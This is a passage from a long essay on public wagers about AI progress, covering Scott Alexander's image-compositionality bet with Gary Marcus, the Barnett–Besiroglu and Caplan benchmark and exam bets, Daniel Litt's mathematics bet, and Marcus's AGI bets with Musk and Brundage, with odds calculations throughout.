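DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right and still lost, though three could have been enough if each had been for a different prompt. This requirement kept a model from winning with one easy prompt. With a 22% success rate on every prompt, DALL-E 3 would have had a more than 99% chance of winning. But its successes were concentrated on the cat prompt, and on three prompts it seemed unable to produce the right arrangement at all. The simple calculation above assumes that all prompts are equally hard, so it makes the rule look somewhat more lenient than it was.

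Forecasters had expected a different verdict. The community forecast was 90% on the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), and Alexander reported 62% on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of a question. Some traders were furious with Chen. They had to predict how strictly he would read the prompts as well as how fast image models would improve, and they could not have known from the terms alone that a model might lose a point for an orange-looking ball.

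By the end of 2024, Google's Imagen 3 could put the bell on the llama's tail. Alexander thought it passed three prompts, which would have been enough to win, though its raven picture wasn't stained glass and its fox wore no lipstick. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and let the bet run to its deadline.

On June 1, 2025, a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that generated images in ChatGPT at the time. It passed each of the five on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. A red ball in yellowish light appears orange on the page, but viewers can still see it as red because people judge a colour relative to the light around it.

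Some readers of Astral Codex Ten remained unconvinced. One thought the ball was the usual orange, and that a human artist would have made it unmistakably red. Another pointed out that the dark lines in the stained glass, which represent the metal strips between the panes, often stopped without meeting another line, and would have scored the set four out of five. Even if both pictures fail, the other three are enough for Alexander to win.

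GPT-4o's first-try successes are stronger evidence of its ability than the bet required. A model that drew such prompts correctly half the time would get all five right on single tries only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), so GPT-4o was probably right more often than not on prompts of this kind. Under the bet's terms, Alexander could have won with a model that was nearly always wrong.

It is less clear that greater size produced the improvement. In 2022 Alexander took Imagen's results as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" would be enough. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. GPT-4o instead generates images within the same network that handles its text, and several readers thought this change explained the improvement. The result fits Alexander's original guess that image generators needed a better grasp of language, but it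 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the new design.

### Did Alexander win more than the bet?

Alexander announced his win in a post on July 8, 2025. In the opening sentence, he described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He also took the result as support for his 2022 view that understanding is pattern-matching at a deeper level.

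Marcus replied the next day with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was "markedly better than DALL-E 2", but denied that success on five prompts showed mastery. He called Alexander's argument a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a modest claim and then celebrates as if they had proved a bold one. He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. He argued that generative models can memorise anything and that developers can make extra training data for any problem they know about.

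He was right about the opening sentence, because five prompts were too few to show that a model had mastered compositionality. Alexander had been more careful in 2022, when he said he did not want to claim that Imagen had "fully mastered" it. But the 2025 post also included a new prompt that GPT-4o failed, so its readers did learn that mastery was incomplete.

Marcus's more specific objection was data contamination. The five prompts had been public for three years, so pictures or discussions of them might have entered GPT-4o's training data. In the comments under his post, Alexander answered that the bet was too obscure for a company to train for, and that nobody except AI models had ever made images of the scenes. The second claim is wrong about one of the five scenes. Surge AI asked some of its raters to draw the robot farmer in 2022 and published several of the drawings.

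New prompts of about the same difficulty are a better test, and GPT-4o seems to have done well on them. Alexander said he had tried some, with similar results. A reader who suspected contamination proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the result convincing. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Contamination may have helped a little, but it can't explain GPT-4o's success on scenes that nobody had asked for before.

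Marcus also found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong. He asked for a stage with five characters in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Three more attempts produced similar errors, and GPT-4o also described its own pictures incorrectly when checking them for errors.

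Marcus concluded that the system did well on prompts people had already discussed and worse on new ones. But his stage scene was also much more crowded than anything in the bet. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently, it will draw a scene with five details correctly 59% of the time and a scene with twelve details only 28% of the time. It would fail the crowded scene four times in a row about a quarter of the time. The difference in difficulty could therefore produce the pattern he saw even without contamination.

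Crowding doesn't explain all the failures. A few weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, Marcus had asked Google's Imagen 4 four times for a horse riding an astronaut, an example he made famous in 2022, and it failed every time. It also failed to draw a watch showing 3:20. Watches in advertisements usually show ten past ten, and image models then drew that time almost regardless of the request. Such a picture has only one detail to get right, so the model must be falling back on what it has seen most often, as Marcus had long said statistical learners do.

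One reader's experiment suggests that the failure lay more in drawing than in understanding the request. The reader asked for a short program that would draw the watch, rather than for an image. GPT-4o still got the time wrong, but it no longer defaulted to ten past ten, and Anthropic's Claude got the time more or less right. The reader also found that GPT-4o could draw a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, both lightly reworded versions of Marcus's old examples.

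Marcus's frequent co-author Davis retested GPT-4o in July 2025 on 17 prompts, such as a rabbit with four ears, for *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025). When he had last tried them, in November 2024, the model failed 11. This time it had three chances at each prompt, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. It failed only four of those 11 and none of the other six. Because Davis reran the successes as well as the failures, his test avoided the bias he had found in Alexander's method in 2022. He judged the model "very substantially improved".

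The remaining failures were about how parts fit together. GPT-4o added an eagle's wings to an aeroplane but left its ordinary wings on, and it drew a bicycle without wheels but with a broken chain. Davis also added one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible, and GPT-4o failed that too. Marcus would predict this pattern of improvement on old prompts and failure on new ones, but one new prompt is too few to establish it.

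### The fox with the newspaper

Alexander's own failed prompt described a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. The raven had a key in its mouth, and the fox was reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. GPT-4o included nearly everything but put the raven on a shoulder that was not properly attached to the fox.

He admitted that this was a problem for his view, because a smart person can follow a prompt of any length. He suggested that GPT-4o was like a person who hears a long request once and has to hold all of it in working memory. People can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads but usually need paper for three-digit ones, and he thought language models began to fail at about the same point. If so, an AI that could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and continue should do much better.

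He acknowledged that he could not prove this, and that the comparison was imperfect because a model has the prompt in front of it the whole time. His proposal explains the watch less well, since a time of day is easy to remember. It is more plausible for scenes like the fox, where placing a head or a shoulder early leaves no room for the raven. Human artists deal with this by sketching first.

Alexander invited anyone who disagreed to bet on it. Marcus ended his post by asking, "Want another bet?" It had taken him less than an hour to find half a dozen counterexamples that even a teenager would notice, and he predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander mentioned Marcus's complaint that Alexander had attacked a straw man, but the two seem never to have agreed on terms for a second bet.

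### Image models in 2026

OpenAI has since built a version of what Alexander described. In April 2026 it released ChatGPT Images 2.0, its first image model with "thinking capabilities", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). Ten months earlier, Imagen 4 had failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Within days of the new model's release, a user had it draw a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) posted the result, which has every rider in the right place, though the astronaut's toes look oddly flexible.

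Marcus asked the new model to draw bicycles. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, he conceded that its labelled diagram looked better than his earlier examples, but the label for the rear brake pointed to a large gear and a label for a spoke pointed to empty space. When he asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, the model put part of the gear mechanism inside the back wheel. He took this as evidence that the model doesn't understand what the parts do. He also noted that the average person couldn't complete the task either. That makes it a poor test of the ability he and Alexander had been arguing about, because a person can understand that the fox should wear the lipstick without knowing how a derailleur works.

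A spider makes a better counterexample because anyone can check it. Will Keleher asks each new image generator for the silhouette of a spider with its left front leg missing. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* reports that the new model came closer than any other because it removed a leg, but it was the wrong one. Attempts to correct this produced a spider with five legs and part of the leg that should have been removed. Google's Nano Banana detected its error, but its spider still had eight legs.

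Single pictures can't show how often a model fails, so researchers use large sets of prompts. On GenEval, a 2023 test that covers colours, counts and positions of a few objects, scores have risen from 61% to about 90%. Part of the remaining 10% comes from errors by the test's automatic judge, a counterpart to the dispute over the red basketball. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) warned in *GenEval 2* that the automatic judges in such tests fail to keep up with newer image models. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow a prompt more closely, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine pictures that GenEval's judge had rejected and found that some did satisfy their prompts.

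GenEval 2 is harder, with 800 prompts that each specify between three and ten details. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports getting a correct image for every prompt from two models, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1, the developer version of the image generator that had won Alexander's bet. The researchers generated candidates, had the models edit the ones that were partly right, and checked the final images both by eye and with an automatic judge. As in the bet, they needed only one correct image per prompt. With enough attempts and corrections, 2025 models can draw scenes with ten specified details, but the first image a user gets may still be wrong.

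*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests current image models on 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. The prompts include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and 23 dice that add up to 131. A model scores on a prompt only if it gets every hard requirement right. The best model, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9%. OpenAI's successive models scored 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%, so the model that won the bet would do very badly on this test, and its 2026 successor does almost three times as well.

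Hu and colleagues selected the prompts for their difficulty, so these low scores don't mean that image models fail three or four ordinary requests out of five. Many of the prompts also test something other than compositionality, such as chemistry (drawing a molecule from its chemical formula) or arithmetic (making 23 dice add up to 131).

The same tests also bear on Alexander's idea about planning. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts before OpenAI's image model drew them, the score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that need a calculation first, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Planning in words helps much more with working out what to draw than with arranging things in space.

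GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5%, higher than any image model, by writing a program that draws the picture. Its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image models. The result agrees with the reader's 2025 experiment with the watch. A language model can often work out an arrangement that an image generator fails to draw, so a wrong picture is weak evidence that an AI has misunderstood the words.

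OpenAI has released two more image models since April, most recently Images 2.6. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, even a 1% error rate would produce 40 million wrong images a week, so Marcus's forecast for the end of 2027 may well come true if it requires only a few clear mistakes. For a fair bet, he and Alexander would have to agree in advance on how many details a prompt may contain and how many attempts the model gets. They would also need to give the same prompts to human illustrators, since Marcus's claim is about a weakness that people don't share.

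## Bets on benchmarks and exams, 2022 to 2026

A test score leaves less room for dispute than a judgment about whether an AI-generated picture shows a fox wearing lipstick, so some people who doubted that AI would advance quickly bet on scores instead. Bettors could also see a loss coming by following the scores, and the doubters in three such bets all came to expect defeat years before their deadlines.

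### Seven events by 2026

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim greatly overstated and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026. They also offered the same bet with a deadline of January 1, 2030, if the other side staked three dollars for each dollar of theirs.

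| Event | What would count | Barnett's later view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| Training cost | Over 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion at cloud prices, to train one model | Would happen if the trend lasted another 3.5 years |
| MATH, competition problems | Over 90%, without a calculator or code | About 80% of the problems are routine |
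| APPS, programming problems | Over 80% of the hardest level, on the first answer | Wrong programs can pass its checks |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | Perhaps easier than he had heard |
| Dishwashing robot | Loads and unloads at near-human speed, with under 1% errors | Still thought he was right |
| Tesla's self-driving | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

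Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. A reader later asked why so few of the site's many believers in imminent AGI had accepted such good terms, and wondered if they believed what they said. Barnett replied that few people had noticed how weak some of the tests were.

The odds are another possible explanation. Helm-Burger's break-even probability was 1,500/2,000, or 75%, so someone who put the chance of dangerous AI at 30% had no obvious reason to take his side of the bet. Barnett answered that the seven events fell well short of AGI and so had to be more likely than AGI. That is true, but they could be more likely than AGI and still have a probability below 75%.

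The two sides also disagreed about which abilities AI would gain first. Barnett said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be close while cars still couldn't drive themselves and robots couldn't wash dishes. The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, could easily imagine this, because an AI might become dangerous through superb software engineering while its grasp of video and movement barely improved. Events have supported the author's view of the order, since AI reached the top level of mathematics before the robot and the car met Barnett's conditions.

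The rule of "no more than one" made the bet riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looks. Suppose that the seven events are independent and each has probability q. The two men win with probability

(1 − q)^7 + 7q(1 − q)^6

which falls to 50% when q is only about 23%. The events were not equally likely, either, so in practice the second-easiest item on the list would decide the bet. If two events had an 80% chance each and the other five had none, Barnett and Besiroglu would still lose 64% of the time (0.8²). Adding a dishwashing robot to the list did nothing to protect them.

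### Barnett concedes

Within three months, Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult. He now downloaded the problems and found that an ordinary algebra program could solve many of them. He also learned that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then, so the old record was a poor guide to what larger models could do. He put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. These were the break-even probabilities for the two bets, so he no longer expected to make money on either.

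Barnett stressed that he had learned more about the dataset than about AI. One reader disagreed, arguing that the jump had revealed ability the models already had, and offered a second bet that replaced MATH with something harder. Barnett declined because he knew of no better dataset and thought he had already been careless enough.

By December 2022 Barnett had also changed his mind about AI. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), he wrote that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake spoils the rest, but that using ChatGPT had persuaded him otherwise. He had also underestimated the gains from scaling and how much companies might spend on it. His median estimate for when AI would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year was now about 2047.

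Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, although none of the seven events had clearly happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and OpenAI had not published those scores. Barnett thought any win would probably be on a technicality. For example, he wrote in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, researchers might stop publishing results on the tests he had chosen. Besiroglu did not concede until December 23, 2023. One of the winners accepted the early settlement, reserved the right to reverse it if the world turned out unexpectedly well, and confirmed that Barnett and Besiroglu had both paid.

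The concessions meant that nobody had to check the list item by item. Google's Gemini Deep Think won the gold medal in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 at the olympiad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a hit for those who had predicted it. A reader who later reviewed the offer judged that all the benchmark and mathematics events had happened, but not the robot or the self-driving car. Barnett and Besiroglu would still have lost if a strict judge had rejected one or two of those results because nobody had published the exact scores required, since they needed at least three of the four to fail.

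### Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan, the economist who had bet Yudkowsky that the world would survive until 2030, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 test in labour economics. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students, but Caplan expected a C-minus. The model scored 31 out of 100, he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. He concluded that it did "a fine job of imitating a very weak GMU econ student" and that enthusiasts were picking out its best answers.

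Scott Aaronson compared this reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Barnett made the same point about the speed of progress in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* (Barnett, 2023). Ten years earlier, a program could barely understand the questions. He challenged Caplan to a bet, and Caplan published the terms in January 2023:

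- By January 30, 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each.
- Caplan will mark them on the scale he uses for his students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, and loses $500 otherwise.
- If Barnett suspects a flawed exam or unfair marking, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist both men accept, who may replace the exam with an earlier one. If more than four are thrown out, the bet is off.
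- Barnett pays his $500 in advance. If either man dies or can't carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep it.

Barnett was now betting on fast progress, nine months after he had offered to bet against it. He had money on both sides until he conceded the earlier bet in March. The two positions conflicted less than they seem to, because he had always distinguished between test scores and effects on the world. He later explained that his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. His bet with Caplan was about college exams, and its deadline was four years after his median date for that definition.

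Caplan would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has probability p of an A on each exam, its chance of at least five As out of six is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

which is about 11% when p is one half. On his own forecast, then, Caplan was 89% likely to win. For an even chance, Barnett needed an AI that earned an A about 74% of the time.

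Two months after ChatGPT nearly failed the exam, GPT-4 got an A on it. Barnett gave it 66 out of 100. In a separate run, described in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He first suspected that the exam was in the model's training data, since he had published the questions and answers in January, but friends assured him that the data was not that recent. He then tried an exam for a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Caplan compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

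Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He did not concede, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning through luck. By the same formula, that implies he expected an AI to get an A on about nine exams in ten. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he called defeat "a reasonable forecast" and said he hoped to get lucky. Under the terms, he owes nothing until an AI has taken all six exams, and neither man seems to have announced that this has happened or that Caplan has paid. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (March 2024) still described him as never having lost a bet.

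### Why the doubters lost so early

Both Barnett and Caplan started from how well AI performed at the time and paid too little attention to how fast it was improving. Barnett admitted that he would have expected to lose if he had extended the existing trends. The clearest example is the computing power used to train the largest models, which by his figures was doubling every six months. Another three and a half years would bring seven doublings, a 128-fold increase.

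Caplan used the wrong history for this bet. His rule that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise concerns their effect on people's lives, while the bet was on the narrower question of whether a program that gets a D can get an A within six years. Earlier tests of language models were better precedents. On MATH, for example, the record had just risen from 6.9% to 50%. One of his readers objected more broadly that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore.

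Bets on numerical tests also resolve early because anyone can run the tests on a new model within days. People could see which way the exam bet was going before its 2029 deadline, whereas a bet on "AGI" can stay open for as long as people disagree about what the word means.

Objective marking explains less of the outcome in Caplan's case. One of his questions asked whether mechanics' wages would "definitely" rise if the government licensed them without improving their work. Caplan's answer was yes, because licensing reduces supply. GPT-4 answered no and got three points out of ten. A reader of Barnett's post sided with GPT-4, pointing out that a licence might be so easy to get that no mechanic would leave the trade. Others complained that Caplan took off points for answers that disagreed with his politics. The verdict was still convincing because Caplan stood to lose $500 by giving GPT-4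 an A.

### Do the scores measure the ability?

A skeptic can accept all these results and still argue, with good evidence, that tests don't fully measure the abilities they are meant to measure. The problems in MATH turned out to be mostly routine, and APPS accepted programs that didn't work. Results also vary between exams in the same subject. GPT-4 could be the best student in one economist's class, but Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that it scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his own second-year finals. A reader of Caplan's blog added that exam results predict little about the skills people need at work.

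The bets are still informative despite the reply. Failing a test of this kind can count heavily against a forecast of imminent AGI, though passing gives it only modest support. Suppose Barnett had thought that two of his events were 95% likely to happen by 2026 if AGI was near, and 45% likely if it was far off. If they had not happened, that would have favoured the view that AGI was far off by a factor of 11 (55/5). The fact that they did happen favours the view that it is near by a factor of only about two (95/45).

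Caplan had cited the D as evidence against the enthusiasts and accepted, as consistency required, that the A was evidence for them. He told The Guardian that the economic effects might be ten times as large as he had expected and still not be huge, because he had expected almost none. He said telephones took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe. He later bet against Holden Karnofsky that AI's economic effects would also come slowly.

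### A bet on research papers

A bet can address the objection by using a test much closer to the real work. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made such a bet with Besiroglu, who, like Barnett, had come to expect fast progress. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that he judged as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026) gives the standard as that of number theory papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and the stakes as $750 from Litt against $250 from Besiroglu. At those stakes, Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even.

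Litt remained cautious after the olympiad gold. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted that July, he pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He said it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon. In November 2026, Williams reported such a proof by Claude, though a mathematician had guided it.

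By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet, he said in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced ten new results on open problems. No AI had yet met the terms, but he thought one would very soon.

Litt told Be Giant that, besides misjudging the date, he had wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models did excellent work, but only in what he called "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They still lacked many of the skills a human mathematician uses, and made up for them with superhuman strengths such as the breadth of their knowledge. Even a test made of real research can therefore mislead someone who assumes that AI must learn skills in the same order humans do.

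## Marcus's bets on general intelligence, from Musk in 2022 to Brundage

Since 2022 Marcus has tried to bet on whether AI will soon be generally intelligent, a much broader question than Litt's bet, which was about one kind of work in one field. There is no agreed test for general intelligence, so Marcus wrote his own. He offered the first version to Elon Musk, who never replied. A longer and harder version became a bet with Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, that runs to the end of 2027.

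### Three offers to Elon Musk

On May 30, 2022, Musk tweeted to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He proposed five tasks for AI, adapted from a list that he and Davis had just written:

1. watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what drives them
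2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without gluing together existing libraries
5. convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a symbolic form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Marcus thought that one or two successes wouldn't show the "general" part of AGI. In June 2024 he added a note that a single system had to do all three. That is a sensible reading of "general", but it made the bet harder to win two years after he had offered it.

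Marcus based his confidence mainly on outliers, situations too rare for a system to learn from. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla driving itself to its owner had hit a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. People can reason about situations they have never encountered, and Marcus thought machines would need several new techniques to do the same. He thought seven years was too short to invent those techniques and then turn them into products.

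Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the $100,000, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on a website beside an older wager about AI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should take the bet or admit that his forecasts were "off-the-cuff hunches", but he did neither.

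Musk has changed his dates several times since then. In April 2024 he guessed AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise that to $10 million, as Marcus explained in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". On August 31, 2026, he predicted AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet $1 million again and had received no reply when he published *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) two days later.

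Marcus complained there, fairly, that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of old forecasts, Taylor judged Musk's forecast for 2025 mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities made it hard to score. But the date that started the argument, 2029, has not yet arrived and is later than any of the dates that replaced it.

Musk's silence is very weak evidence about what he believes. As Wadhwa and Marcus pointed out, half a million dollars is trivial to him, so a refusal can't mean that he calculated the odds and disliked them. He probably ignores most strangers who want to bet with him. Suppose he would ignore such an offer 95% of the time if he believed his forecast and 99% of the time if he did not. Then his silence favours disbelief by a factor of only 1.04. It doesn't prove much about Marcus either. Marcus offered to bet money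 that mattered to him, but it was at risk only if Musk accepted, and Musk had little reason to answer.

The silence may have saved Marcus and his supporters a lot of money. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030, according to figures listed beside Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Anyone who accepted that estimate and bet $100,000 against Marcus at even odds would have expected to gain $92,000 (0.96 × $100,000 − 0.04 × $100,000).

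### The terms of the bet with Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage published a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| Task | Conditions | In the offer to Musk? |
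| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film | Know when to laugh, explain motives and the plot twist, summarise without spoilers or inventions | Yes, with fewer conditions |
| 2. Understand a new mainstream novel | Answer questions reliably, going beyond the literal text | Yes |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | As good as those in the New York Times, with no obvious false statements | No |
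| 4. Play almost any new video game | Master the basics within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | No |
| 5. Write legal briefs | Cogent and persuasive, with no invented cases | No |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of code | Reliably free of bugs, from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Yes |
| 7. Write books | Pulitzer-caliber, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | No |
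| 8. Write screenplays | Oscar-caliber, with little or no human involvement | No |
| 9. Make scientific discoveries | Paradigm-shifting and Nobel-caliber, with little or no human involvement | No |
| 10. Put mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | All of 20 papers from different areas | Yes, for arbitrary proofs |

They left out cooking and other physical tasks because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robots. They describe four of the tasks as ones ordinary adults can do, two as requiring an expert, and four as at the limit of what the best people can do. A later amendment added the comparison with the New York Times, which puts the obituaries beyond most ordinary adults.

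This is a much harder test than the one Marcus offered Musk. An AI that could follow films, understand novels and formalise proofs would have won the 2022 bet for Musk, but would score only three out of ten here. One reader told Marcus he had got a good deal, because hardly any people can write a prize-winning novel or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, so those tasks require more than AGI. Brundage accepted the terms, however, and the tasks suit his prediction. In 2025 he expected, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, and such a system should be able to write a good screenplay.

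A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. In June 2026, halfway through the term of the bet, the published text still named no judges. The judges must consider whether a task was technically feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at roughly $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort, so AI can pass a task that no company has attempted. The systems may be somewhat tailored to a task, as a person might study films before writing one, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

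The cost rule is fair to Brundage, but it will be hard to apply. A full test of one task could cost $1 million, about 45 times the two donations combined, and neither man has promised to pay for one. The judges will probably have to rely on what companies and users have already done with AI, and guess at the rest.

### What Brundage needs to win

Brundage stakes $20,000 against $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even at about 9%. But both men have promised to make their donations whoever wins, so the result decides only which charity gets the money. Brundage's favourite charity gets $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses, whereas without the bet he would have given it $20,000.

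Suppose Brundage thinks that a dollar does v times as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. If his chance of winning is p, his average gain is

p × $2,000 × (1 − v) − (1 − p) × $20,000 × (1 − v)

Brundage still breaks even at 91% whatever v is, because (1 − v) multiplies both parts. But if he likes Marcus's charity nearly as much as his own, v is close to 1 and he has almost nothing to lose. The two men attributed the odds to Brundage's "strong confidence", and that statement is better evidence of his view than the money is.

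Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so AI can fail at no more than two. Three of the tasks involve writing books, writing screenplays and making scientific discoveries, so AI must manage at least one of these. If it manages only one, it must also do all seven of the other tasks. It needs six of the seven if it manages two, and five if it manages all three.

If the tasks are independent and each of the seven has a 95% chance, Brundage would need about a 73% chance on each of the other three to reach his break-even point of 91%. If each of the three had only a 50% chance, he would win about 74% of the time, which would make this a bad bet at ten to one.

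The tasks aren't really independent. An AI that could write a great novel could probably easily understand one. Brundage was in effect betting on a single event, the arrival of AI that is better than people at nearly everything. If that happens by 2027, AI should become able to do most of the tasks at about the same time. If it doesn't, he could lose by many tasks or by only one.

### Seven tasks that require reliability

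Taylor also recorded Marcus's 2025 forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Marcus added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were done. Taylor judged him correct, though she allowed that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". He did not go through the ten tasks one by one, but mentioned as examples that machines make things up and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels.

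The way the two men worded the tasks makes his count easier to defend than it may seem. Tasks 1 to 6 and task 10 all require the AI to make few or no mistakes, so an AI can be useful for all seven kinds of work and still fail the tasks. For example, a film summary must include nothing that didn't happen in the film, a brief must contain no invented cases, and the AI must reliably write code without bugs.

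Except for the mathematics task, the terms don't specify how many attempts the judges should examine, and this could decide the bet. A model that invents a case in one legal brief out of a hundred has an 82% chance of writing 20 clean briefs in a row (0.99^20), but only a 13% chance of writing 200 (0.99^200). It would probably pass if the judges read 20 briefs and fail if they read 200. A fair panel would also want to know how often lawyers make mistakes, but the terms don't require that comparison.

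Nobody seems to have tested an AI on the film, game, obituary or brief tasks under the terms of the bet. The novel task looks the easiest. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. But Brundage's deadline is two years earlier, and the bet requires a new novel whose reviews the AI hasn't read, to avoid data contamination.

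The evidence on code is mixed. In October 2026 Ars Technica reported a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review what the agents wrote (summarized in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the code was bad, because reviewers who can't tell in advance which parts are wrong have to read the good code too. But it does suggest that the companies involved don't yet trust agents to deliver 10,000 lines without a bug.

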